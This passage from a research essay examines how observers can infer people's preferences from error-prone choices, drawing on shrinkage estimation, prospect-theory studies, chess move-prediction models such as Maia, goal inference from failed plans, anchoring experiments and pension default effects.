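Nilsson and colleagues tested hierarchical estimation on simulated choices, where they knew the true parameters. Scheibehenne and Pachur report that it recovered these parameters somewhat more accurately than estimating each person separately did, and that its estimates varied less. But all the simulated people had the same parameters, so the test favoured hierarchical estimation, which pulls each person's estimates towards the group average.

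In *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Murphy and ten Brincke (2018) found that pooling data from real people made individual estimates of risk preferences significantly more reliable. Several sets of parameters often fit a person's choices about equally well, so Murphy and ten Brincke used information about the population to choose between them, just as we used the mixture of drivers in each town to interpret the commuter's route. Choosing the more common explanation is right for most people but wrong for anyone whose choices have the rarer one.

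Scheibehenne and Pachur checked for this problem. Their 64 participants made 138 choices in each of two sessions a week apart, with outcomes from a loss of €1,000 to a gain of €1,200. If the parameters describe stable features of a person, they should change little in a week. Pooling brought the two weeks' estimates closer together but did not consistently improve the correlation between them, which depends on whether people with high values in the first week also have high values in the second. For the noise parameter in a rival model of risky choice, pooling reduced the correlation from 0.74 to 0.29.

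Some participants had extreme values in both weeks, so those values were probably real, but pooling still pulled them towards the average. The pull was strongest where the model could hardly distinguish two parameters, because each parameter was then more uncertain and its estimate depended more on the population. In the prospect theory model, α and θ had a correlation of −0.92 at the group level, since a person with larger subjective values and noisier choices behaves almost the same as one with smaller values and less noisy choices.

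Pooling improved predictions on one measure but made little difference on another. The prospect theory model assigned about the same average probability to people's actual choices in the second week with and without pooling. The other measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower scores are better, and random guessing scores 191. Pooling improved the model's score from 149 to 141.

Few real users will answer 138 questions about lotteries. When Scheibehenne and Pachur kept only 14 choices per person and repeated the comparison with the rival model, pooling raised predictive accuracy by about 4 percent. Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2022), in *Behavioral welfare economics and risk preferences*, likewise found that hierarchical methods could reliably estimate how much people gained or lost from their decisions, using far fewer choices per person. They applied Bayesian estimates of risk preferences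 to insurance purchases, and the method affected which purchases they judged worthwhile.

Knowledge of the population also allows richer error models. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* (2025) uses it to estimate a value function under which a person may seek risk when the stakes are small. A single person's choices might not be enough to estimate such a flexible curve. Adding parameters again makes estimation harder, though. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* (2020) recommends checking, before running an experiment, how much each parameter would change the predicted choices. If a parameter barely changes them, its estimate will come mostly from the prior.

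### Fewer errors in total, larger errors for some

Statisticians have known since the 1950s that shrinkage can help the group at the expense of a few members. Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives the central theorem, which Willard James and Charles Stein proved in 1961. Suppose an analyst has one noisy measurement of each of three or more unknown quantities, and the noise follows a bell curve. Shrinking all the measurements towards a common point, by an amount calculated from the data, lowers the expected total squared error. It does so whatever the true quantities are. (If the common point is the measurements' own average, the analyst needs at least four.)

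This is a strong average-case guarantee, because it doesn't require the population to have any particular shape. It does not extend to each individual.

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) illustrates both points with baseball batting averages, the share of attempts on which a player gets a hit. It uses 18 players' averages from their first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 (on a transformed scale) and gave better predictions for 15 of the 18 players.

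Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter. The table compares him with two other players. The fourth column shows a compromise they also tried, which limits how far a prediction may move from the player's own record.

| Player | First 45 attempts | Shrunk prediction | Shrunk, with a limit | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.351 | 0.346 |
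| Howard | 0.356 | 0.281 | 0.308 | 0.276 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.218 | 0.316 |

Clemente and Frank Howard both started very well. Luck explained most of Howard's start but not most of Clemente's, and 45 attempts were too few to tell the difference. Full shrinkage gave a nearly perfect prediction for Howard but one that was far too low for Clemente. Limiting the shrinkage made the prediction for Clemente almost exactly right and the other two predictions worse.

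A simulation in Efron's chapter shows the effect with ten true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Over 1,000 repetitions, shrinkage lowered the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. It improved the estimates of the first nine values but nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

Efron and Morris had proposed such limits in 1971, as a compromise between trusting the population and trusting the individual's data. With 18 players, full shrinkage can make the expected squared error for one unlucky player 4.6 times as large as using his own record alone. Their limit lowered this worst case to about 1.5 times and kept 80 percent of the reduction in total error. At least for this kind of problem, a limit can therefore protect unusual people with a fairly small loss of overall accuracy.

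Suppose the estimate from Grace's own choices has a standard error of 0.5, and the observer may move that estimate by at most half a standard error. He would then use a λ of 1.25 instead of 1.5 and value her guitar at $80. If he had watched her make only a few choices, the standard error would be larger and he could move the estimate further. The limit therefore protects people least when the observer has only just met them.

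The theorem is also about errors in the parameters, and errors in what things are worth to a person can follow a different scale. If Grace's guitar is worth $100 divided by her λ, and λ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the guitar is equally likely to be worth $100 or $50, so its expected value is $75. Dividing $100 by the average λ of 1.5 gives $67.

Efron's chapter also raises the question of which people to learn from. It describes doctors who want to predict a 55-year-old's kidney function from data on 157 healthy volunteers. Since function declines with age, it makes sense to base the prediction on the trend for his age, not the overall average. Similarly, Clemente had hit excellently for years, and a prior that included those years would have given a higher estimate of his batting average. To help Grace in this way, the observer would need to know which people resemble her in how they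 treat losses.

### Agreement between averages

In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, 80 percent of participants preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. But 65 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so anyone who weighted probabilities accurately would choose the same way both times.

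In 2020, Ruggeri and colleagues put the original 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94 percent of the items, although some effects were weaker than in the original study.

Such percentages describe groups, so they don't determine how many individuals make both typical choices. If 80 percent make the typical choice in the first question and 65 percent in the second, anywhere from 45 to 65 percent could make both. Two countries could have identical percentages even if many more people in one of them reverse their choice. So the replication is good evidence that the pattern exists nearly everywhere, but much weaker evidence about how likely any given person is to show it.

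In *Risk and Rationality* (2010), Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper used a statistical model to sort individual participants from three experiments, two in Switzerland and one in China, into types. In each experiment, about 80 percent distorted probabilities roughly as prospect theory describes. The other 20 percent weighted them almost accurately and mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. The model assigned nearly everyone to one type with little doubt.

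This is encouraging for population priors. A single bell curve would pull estimates for the accurate 20 percent towards distortions they do not have. With a two-peaked prior, the analyst can infer a person's group from her own choices and pull her estimate only towards that group. The analyst needs enough of her choices to identify her group, and must have included her type in the prior.

Overall percentages are a poor guide to how common each type is. Suppose 60 percent of a crowd take a sure amount and 40 percent a gamble. It could be that 60 percent always play safe and 40 percent always gamble, or that 20 percent always play safe and 80 percent choose at random. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifying Behavioral Types* that such data cannot reveal the shares unless the analyst can match each type with a different option that it might choose. This is impossible with three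 types and only two options. Watching people choose on several occasions can make it possible to distinguish more types.

Reference points also vary between people. Bleichrodt and Spinu (2015) ran an experiment with stakes of up to a week's salary. Most participants compared outcomes either with what they already had or with a "security level", the highest amount they could be sure of getting. Between 10 and 20 percent used their expectations. In a choice between a gamble that pays €20 or €100 and one that pays €40 or €60, every outcome is a gain for someone who starts from what she has, so λ has no effect. If she instead uses her security level of €40, receiving €20 is a loss and λ matters a good deal. An observer who assumed the wrong reference point would have to explain her caution in some other way, perhaps as a stronger dislike of risk.

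### Loss aversion outside the laboratory

A λ of 2 may be typical mainly of students. In 2018, Jonathan Chapman, Erik Snowberg, Stephanie Wang and Colin Camerer measured loss aversion in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Their method, called DOSE, chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers, so a short survey can give a fairly precise estimate for an individual. About half of the sample was loss tolerant, weighing gains more heavily than equal losses. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found that a strong majority were loss averse.

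Someone with a λ of 0.5 who made the same choice as Grace would value the guitar at $200. An observer who assumed a λ of 2 would estimate that value at $50, a quarter of the correct figure.

The misreading would also be worse for some people than for others. Chapman and colleagues found that people who scored lower on tests of cognitive ability were more often loss tolerant. Such people seldom take part in university experiments, so a prior built from those experiments would fit people like the participants but be inaccurate for many others. A broader sample would correct the average, but half the population falls on each side of 1, so even the correct average is a poor guess about any one person.

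### Whether one person has one attitude to risk

Some of the variation in a person's estimates, which shrinkage treats as noise around a fixed value, may reflect what the person pays attention to. In *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention*, Pachur and colleagues (2018) recorded which information people looked at before choosing, and found that loss aversion was correlated with the relative attention people gave to losses and gains. In a second experiment, steering participants' attention towards one or the other shifted their estimated loss aversion (λ). Loss aversion measured on a screen that emphasises losses may therefore be too high for the same person elsewhere.

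The preferences people express also seem to depend on how researchers ask. In a classic experiment, people compare a high chance of a moderate prize with a low chance of a large one. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Some psychologists have concluded that people have no stable preferences to measure and instead form preferences when asked.

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the safer bet but makes more random errors when stating prices than when choosing. Then 90 percent might choose the safer bet while only 60 percent price it higher, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Across 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones, 70 to 80 percent showed the usual gap, with more caution in choices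 than in prices. Yet 80 to 90 percent were statistically consistent with stable preferences.

The newer experiments had collected choices and prices from the same people, which allowed a stricter test. O'Donoghue and colleagues divided these data into 84 groups and assumed that preferences and noise both followed bell curves. They now rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of the groups. The difference between choices and prices also lost its usual direction, with choices showing more caution in roughly half the groups and less in the other half. People tended to be more cautious in choices when the alternative to a sure amount was a lottery with two outcomes, and more cautious in prices when the lottery had three.

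They acknowledge that rejecting stability could also mean the bell curves were wrong. But if the result holds, no single correction can account for how the observer asked his questions. He would need a prior over how people respond to each kind of question, as well as one over how people differ.

### Whether biases go together

A population prior would be more informative if one bias predicted others. An observer who saw Grace weigh probabilities accurately could then guess that she also resists temptation and anchoring. A hierarchical model can represent these correlations with a joint distribution over the bias parameters, so evidence about one shifts the estimates of the others.

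Some evidence supports this. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2023) measured 17 biases in a nationally representative panel of Americans. Most people had several, and those with one tended to have others. This relationship was stronger after correcting for measurement error. In *Econographics* (2023), Chapman, Mark Dean and colleagues took 21 measures of behaviour from 1,000 Americans, including attitudes to risk, time and other people. The measures fell into six clusters.

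Six clusters are much simpler than 21 separate traits, but they also mean that people do not differ along one scale from rational to irrational. A correlation between two biases may also be of little help in inferring an individual's biases. If the correlation is 0.3, one bias accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in the other.

Even when theory links two biases, how strongly a person shows one may not predict how strongly they show the other. Prospect theory uses loss aversion to explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. People show both on average, but Chapman, Dean and colleagues found no relation between the two when they measured them in the same people. So if Grace refused to sell her guitar for less than twice what she would pay for one like it, the observer could not safely conclude that she would turn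 down a fair coin flip.

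## Chess players, whose goal is known

We can't check which of Grace's choices were mistakes, because we can't look up what a guitar is worth to her. In chess, the rules set the goal, and programs called engines play so much better than people that they can estimate how much each move hurt a player's chances. Researchers also have plenty of moves to study, since people played over a billion games online in 2019. Chess should therefore be one of the easiest places to learn the patterns of error that might reveal what people want.

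### Mistakes shared at one level of skill

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human chess moves. The training games came from Lichess, a free website that rates players by their results. The average rating is about 1500, and a tenth of players are above 2000. Each network learned from 12 million games at one rating level, and the nine levels range from 1100 to 1900. Given the current position and each side's last six moves, a network assigns a probability to every legal move. Unlike an engine, it does not search through the moves that might follow.

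The usual way to make a chess engine beatable is to limit how many moves ahead it can search. This amounts to a simple model of bounded planning, but it predicts people's moves badly. Versions of the engine Stockfish with different limits matched between 33 and 41 percent of human moves. The strongest versions did best for players of almost every level, including weak ones, so weak players don't choose moves like a strong engine that searches fewer moves ahead. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46 percent. Maia matched 46 to 53 percent, and each of its networks did best on players close to the level it had learned from.

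Many of the moves Maia predicts correctly are good ones, though, and it is less accurate about bad ones. A second experiment gives better evidence of shared mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a network to predict blunders, which they define as moves that cut the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set in which half the moves were blunders, it was right 67.7 percent of the time from the position alone, and 71.7 percent when also given details such as the players' ratings and remaining time. For positions that many people had faced, another network predicted whether more than a tenth of them had blundered, with 76.9 percent accuracy (guessing would get 50 percent). So some positions are hard for people in general, and a network can learn to recognise them.

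Players at different levels also have a lot in common. The networks for 1100-rated and 1900-rated players predicted the same move in 65 percent of positions. But because the nine networks learned separately, *Maia-2* (2024) points out, they might predict a good move at one level, a horrible mistake at the next and a good move again at the one after that. Maia-2 uses a single network for all levels. Its successor, Maia-3, presented in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), matched 57.1 percent of moves on a test where Maia-2 matched 52.0 percent and the original Maia 51.6 percent.

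All these networks are of limited use for inferring values because each is a policy, not a planner. None takes a reward function as input, so they cannot predict how a 1500-rated player would play if she were trying to lose. Comparing Maia's moves with an engine's shows typical mistakes but not the process that produces them. An observer would need to know that process to predict the mistakes players would make in pursuit of a different goal.

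### Models of individual players

Players of equal strength still err in different ways. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, continued Maia's training on one person's games at a time. This raised its accuracy in predicting that person's moves by 4 to 5 percentage points, close to the gap between Maia and ordinary engines. Given 100 games by one of 400 players, the personal models could identify the player 98 percent of the time. They could also identify players from their mistakes alone.

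The method needed about 5,000 games from each person, or around 1,000 hours of play. Fewer than 1 percent of Lichess players have played that many. With 1,000 games per person, the personal models did worse than the population model.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, got useful results from 20 games. They trained Maia-2 on a set of frequent players, called prototypes, spread evenly across skill levels. For a new player, another network finds the prototypes she most resembles. Her model starts as a weighted average of those prototypes' models and then adjusts to her own moves. This works like shrinkage towards similar people instead of towards everyone. Twenty games raised accuracy from 51.5 to 53.2 percent, and 500 games raised it only to 53.7 percent.

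Accuracy fell when Tang and colleagues took all the prototypes from one part of the skill range. Their test may have been easier than real use, because the "new" players had long records and the model was given only the beginning of each. Someone who really has played only 20 games may still be changing how she plays.

In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) found that a personal model starts to improve predictions after about two games, but improves them less for stronger players. The model reduced log loss by 1.4 percent for players rated 1000 to 1250 and by only 0.3 percent for those rated 2250 to 2500. Stronger players have fewer reasonable moves to choose from. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes earlier work in which a method for modelling individuals did substantially worse with higher-rated players, because they play more alike.

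Population models are worse at predicting the moves of the weakest and strongest players. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), which divides players into seven skill groups, reports the largest drops in accuracy for novices and experts. Carlson's experiments suggest a reason for the drop among the very best players. He gave a network the 16 moves that Maia-3 considered most likely, together with Stockfish's evaluation of each. For players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy in fast games from 60.1 to 66.1 percent. The evaluations helped most when Maia-3's first choice was a tactical mistake that the player avoided.

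Maia-3 therefore predicted that elite players would make mistakes that they in fact avoided. An observer who used such an error model to infer goals might mistake an excellent move for a sign of unusual preferences. Collecting more public games would not necessarily fix this, because the games can come from the wrong population. Before Carlson removed them, engines and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up 76 to 98 percent of the data from players rated above 3000.

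### Inferring how far people plan

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) proposed using a planner as an error model in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. Someone might prefer an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to reach, but go for the blue one when the way to the orange star is hard to find. If the best route is no longer than before, noisy rationality cannot explain the change, because in that model choices depend only on what each option is worth, not on how hard that is to work out.

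In their model, a person searches for a good action step by step and stops when her budget, b, runs out. Her budget can differ from one decision to the next, so the probability of an action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = Σ_b P(b | person) · P(a | s, R, b)

The observer looks for the reward function R and the distribution of budgets that make the observed actions most probable. Trying every budget adds little computation, because a 20-step search also produces the results of all the shorter searches.

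Jacob and colleagues tested the model on mazes, chess and a colour game. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The models predicted the next move in the mazes and chess, and the colour a speaker meant in the colour game. The middle column gives results for rival models that fit a noise level or, for chess, a different setting of the search.

| Task | Best model with a fixed budget | Rival fitted model | Inferred budget |
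|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes (simulated) | 16 | 20 | 44 |
| Colour game (people) | 83.3 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Chess (people) | 43.6 | 43.8 | 44.2 |

In the mazes, five simulated walkers with search depths between 1 and 20 headed for exits with different rewards. The model recovered their depths almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to the rewards it inferred, even though the walkers used exactly the kind of planner the model assumes. So an observer can apparently measure someone's limits very well and still be wrong about what she wants.

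In the colour game, the model had to infer the goals of real people. A speaker saw three colours and described one so that a listener could pick it out, and the researchers knew which one. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other person would understand or use words. The model inferred that the least successful pairs described colours literally, while more successful speakers sometimes took the listener into account. This is a plausible account of how the speakers differ, but it hardly helped the model identify the colour they meant. When Jacob and colleagues fitted budgets to the difficulty of each round instead of the players' skill, accuracy fell to 82.7 percent, slightly below that of the model with no such reasoning.

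For chess, they assumed that everyone wants to win and inferred only the budgets. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in longer games. That pattern is better evidence for the model than its gain of 0.4 percentage points over the rival. It also shows that a player's budget varies, so an observer can't measure it once and use it everywhere.

Chess is so complex that it is hard to measure how many moves ahead a person looks, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They modeled people's moves with a planner that scores positions by their visible features, explores the most promising continuations first and stops at a random point. The settings that best fit each person's moves implied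 that players planned more moves ahead when they were more skilled or had more time. A later study, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, used the average setting for experienced players, and the search went about five moves deep.

The planner describes these players well but could probably be improved. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* uses neural networks to estimate how accurate any model of the game could be, and treats the planner as a good starting point for refinement. The planner's estimates of how far ahead players look also depend on how it scores positions. A player who recognises a winning pattern at a glance may make the same move as one who found it by looking five moves ahead. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, connect the study to a long debate about whether expertise comes mainly from recognising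 patterns or from looking ahead.

### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

If a planner makes mistakes like people's, an observer can also use it to infer a person's unknown goal. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues did this in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), using a planner that Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had developed a year earlier. The planner looks a few steps ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again. Alanqary and colleagues added two other kinds of mistake: slips in carrying out an action and temporary confusion about the goal.

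In one puzzle, a character in a maze wants one of three gems, and each key it finds opens only one door. Two doors block the red gem, and the character opens the first without collecting the other keys it needs, so it gets stuck at the second. An observer who assumes noisy rationality treats opening the first door as evidence against wanting the red gem, because the character is assumed to know the whole maze and so to know that it has just put that gem out of reach. This observer shifts towards the yellow gem, which the character can still get without a key. An observer who assumes the limited planner, which could easily have overlooked the second door, becomes confident that the character wants the red gem as soon as the first door opens, and so did human observers.

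In the other puzzle, a character stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spells "paer", people infer that it meant "pear". Under noisy rationality, "reap" is more likely, because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Over 16 scenes of each kind, the new model's answers correlated with average human judgements at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the words. It did slightly worse than a model with ordinary noise on gem scenes in which the character merely slipped. The samples were small (18 and 27 people), and the observer had to choose among only three gems or five words. Alanqary and colleagues designed the scenes to contain the kinds of mistakes in their model, so the scenes can't be used to estimate how often real people make them.

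### Taking an error model outside the game

Suppose an observer has learned from chess how Ivan errs and wants to use this to infer what he values in a job. Her error model must accept any goal, which Jacob and colleagues' planner does but Maia does not. Ivan must also err in the same way when he chooses a job, or his errors must change in a way she can predict. Finally, what she measured in chess must have a clear meaning outside chess.

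The last condition can be hard to meet. Suppose one job pays 3 a year, and another pays 2 a year for three years and 6 a year after that. Ivan takes the first. If he looks three years ahead, he compares 9 with 6, and the pay is enough to explain his choice. If he looks six years ahead, he has turned down 24 for 18, so he probably dislikes the work in the second job. An observer who knows that Ivan looks three moves ahead in chess still can't tell which is true, because chess moves don't convert into years. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* notes that planning depth has no unique definition, and measures it by how many gems a person considers collecting in one plan.

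Some evidence suggests that a person's habits carry over to slightly different situations. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) modelled eight of the world's best players using only their games against other people, then had the models play one another. The models' choice of openings resembled the real games between these players. With one of the study's two methods, the correct pairing of models with players gave the closest resemblance of all 40,320 possible pairings. The other method mainly improved the match with the real results.

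Maia-3 learned from blitz games, in which players have only a few minutes. In games between players rated above 2500, Carlson's model had a lower log loss than Maia-3, by 2.2 percent for blitz and 9.3 percent for slower games. This suggests that a model of people's hurried moves fits their slower ones less well, even though the rules and the aim are the same.

General patterns seem to carry over from one game to another better than exact numbers do. When Carlson adapted his method to Go, he had to retrain the model on Go games, but engine analysis again helped to predict the best players. It reduced log loss by about 2 percent for professionals and made almost no difference for amateurs. Alanqary and colleagues used the same basic planner for gems and words but fitted its settings separately. The best value for the randomness of its search was 0.5 for the gems and 0.02 for the words. Knowing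 only the general pattern might still be enough for some purposes, since assuming a bias of the wrong strength often helped the observer in Chan and colleagues' simulations.

Evidence about expertise is less encouraging. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* contrasts experienced players' deep search with the quick, shallow simulation people use in games that are new to them. An observer who assumed that newcomers plan like experts would overestimate their foresight and mistake some of their oversights for preferences.

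*Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes the template theory, according to which chess experts memorise thousands of typical arrangements of pieces and the moves that suit them. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon found that a master remembered positions from real games much better than weaker players did, but lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. If skill consists largely of such memories, it doesn't help a grandmaster choose a pension, and her rating is a poor guide to how well she will choose. Wei Ji Ma, one of van Opheusden's co-authors, said in a statement published by Medical Xpress (2023) that connecting planning in the laboratory to planning in real life was still a crucial task.

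### Players who want something else

Every error model learned from chess also depends on the players having wanted to win. Suppose Nadia needs only a draw in the last round to win a tournament. She can choose a sharp move that gives her a 40 percent chance of winning the game and a 30 percent chance of a draw, or a quiet one that gives her 10 and 80 percent. The quiet move is better for her, because it gives her a 90 percent chance of winning the tournament, compared with 70 percent for the sharp one. But it looks like a small mistake by the usual scoring, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw, because it is worth 0.50 and the sharp move 0.55.

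Other players want to teach or to play an attractive game. A teacher may allow a pupil's attack so that the pupil can practise it, and an amateur may sacrifice a queen for the pleasure of it. Even a player who wants only to win may have good reasons for a move that an engine scores badly. She may set a trap that a perfect opponent would avoid but her actual opponent probably won't. McIlroy-Young and colleagues left out the fastest games because players make many more mistakes in them, sometimes on purpose, to avoid running out of time.

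Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing games that the players were very probably trying to win, but to do so they need to know something about the players. The record of moves can also leave out choices that reveal other aims. Hanna's simulated players never resign or agree to a draw, although real players do both. If Nadia's opponent had offered a draw and she had accepted, her acceptance would have shown what she wanted more clearly than any of her moves.

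## Prices, defaults and taxes, where economists must decide what counts as error

Behavioural welfare economics studies whether a price, a tax or a policy leaves people better off when their choices may be mistaken. Economists in this field try to correct choices for common biases, so they must first decide which influences on a choice count as errors. A chess engine can identify blunders because the rules define what the players are trying to achieve, but no rules define what a shopper wants from a keyboard or an employee from a pension.

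### Prices that follow a meaningless number

Anchoring occurs when people's numerical judgements drift towards a number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested it on 55 business students and six products with an average shop price of about $70. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. The purchases were real, and a random device decided which of the two answers counted. The table gives the average offers for three of the products.

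| Students, by last two digits | Keyboard | Ordinary wine | Chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $16.09 | $8.64 | $9.55 |
| Second fifth | $26.82 | $14.45 | $10.64 |
| Middle fifth | $29.27 | $12.55 | $12.45 |
| Fourth fifth | $34.55 | $15.45 | $13.27 |
| Highest fifth | $55.64 | $27.91 | $20.64 |

The students' rankings varied far less than the prices they would pay. More than 95 percent valued the keyboard above a trackball and a highly rated wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a wide range of acceptable prices. Someone willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine may agree to $25 because her digits are 25. She then values the better wine at more than $25, so her later answers are consistent with an arbitrary first one.

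Unfamiliarity with the product doesn't seem to explain this. In a second experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second sound. Some then considered hearing it again for a payment of 10 cents, some for 50 cents, and the rest considered no price. When they later named their own price for listening to such sounds, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, the 50-cent group for 60, and the rest for 44.

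Later results vary. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe a Swedish study that found the effect for five of six products. In their own experiments the effect was strong, near the middle of the range of earlier results. They also tested whether differences in procedure, such as using computer-generated numbers instead of social security digits, explained the conflicting results, and found that they did not.

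Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failed replication. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the unpleasant sound and reported that the replication had failed. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones.

Averaged over many studies, the anchoring effect seems real but smaller than it first appeared. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in economics*, pooled 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect, whether or not real money was at stake. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers judgements of every kind, reports a large effect overall, but a smaller effect or none when the anchor is a random number or when people are paid for their answers.

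### Why the average does not give one buyer's price

Suppose an observer accepts the original figures. Across the five groups, the average offer for the keyboard rises by about 43 cents for each extra dollar in the anchor. Olga's digits are 90, and she offers $56. To correct her offer, the observer has to decide which anchor would have been neutral. If it is 50, the keyboard is worth $39 to her. If it is zero, the keyboard is worth $17. Knowing the average effect precisely would not help him choose between the two anchors.

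Paul's digits are also 90, and he also offers $56, but he types all day and would have offered the same whatever his digits were. The correction that might be right for Olga would take at least $17 off Paul's offer, which was already accurate. There could easily be people like Paul, because the digits accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in offers for the keyboard.

To tell Olga from Paul, the observer would have to measure how susceptible each is to anchors, but *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* reports that such measurements are unreliable. Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner described a general reason for this in 2018. Experiments replicate best when nearly everyone shows the effect to the same degree, which leaves little difference between people to measure. One correction would suit everyone if this similarity fully explained the unreliability,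 but we can't tell from an unreliable test whether people are alike or the test is bad at detecting their differences.

There may also be no true price to find. The digits are random, so students with high and low numbers should have the same tastes on average. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, concludes that the same person can value an item at $10 or at $30, depending on historical accidents. O'Donoghue and colleagues showed that conflicting answers about lotteries can come from noise around a stable preference, but noise alone would not make offers rise with the digits. An observer can be fairly confident that Olga wants the keyboard more than the trackball, but he may have to accept that her price is a range.

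In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017), Stuart Armstrong asked what makes us so certain that anchoring is a bias and not an odd reward function. Olga might enjoy paying prices close to her own digits. We dismiss this possibility because we assume that her digits have nothing to do with how much a keyboard benefits her. We did not get that assumption from her offers, but it is very plausible here, and economists rely on a more general version of it.

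### Learning from people who ignore the default

Economists use the term "frame" for a feature of a decision that can change what people choose without changing which option they prefer. A common example is the default, the option people get if they do nothing. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) develops a way to infer preferences from choices that a frame has influenced, even if each person chooses only once.

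Suppose a company asks customers whether it may use their data for advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40 percent give permission. When they have to opt out, 65 percent do. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- The default does not affect whether a customer prefers to share her data.
- Chance, or something equivalent, determines which default she faces.
- If she would choose the same option under both defaults, she prefers it.
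- If the default affects her choice, it pulls her towards the default and never away from it.

Under these assumptions, a customer who goes against the default must be consistent, meaning that she would make the same choice under either one. The 40 percent who opt in would therefore always share their data, and the 35 percent who opt out would never share it. The other 25 percent follow the default. If a is the share who accept when they have to opt in and b the share who accept when they have to opt out, then

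share of consistent people who prefer to accept = a / (a + 1 − b)

which here is 0.40/0.75, or 53 percent. The method does not identify any preference among the 25 percent who follow the default. If all of them would rather share their data, 65 percent of customers prefer sharing, and if none of them would, 40 percent do.

The fourth assumption rules out customers who resist whatever the company suggests. Such customers go against both defaults, so the method would mistake them for people with firm preferences. Without this assumption, anywhere from 5 to 100 percent of customers might prefer to share their data.

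People who follow the default may not want the same things as everyone else. Goldin and Reck give an invented example in which assuming that they do leads to the wrong answer. At first, 25 percent of customers follow the default, and 53 percent of the rest share their data, which suggests that a majority prefer sharing. A change such as an easier form then reduces the proportion who follow the default to 5 percent. Only a quarter of the customers who start to choose for themselves share their data. Now 45 percent of all customers always share and 50 percent never do, so the true proportion who prefer sharing must lie between 45 and 50 percent.

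### From consistent employees to everyone else

Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American insurance and health care firm that Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea had studied. In 1998 the firm stopped asking new employees whether they wanted to join its pension plan and began to enrol them unless they objected. Membership was 49.1 percent under the first policy and 85.9 percent under the second. So 63.2 percent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 percent of these preferred to join. The estimate for all employees depends on assumptions about what the rest preferred.

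| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They follow the default because the choice matters little to them | 56% | 69% |

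The last assumption lowers the estimate because people who barely care are split more evenly. If most employees gain from joining but the gains vary, nearly as many would lose slightly as would gain slightly.

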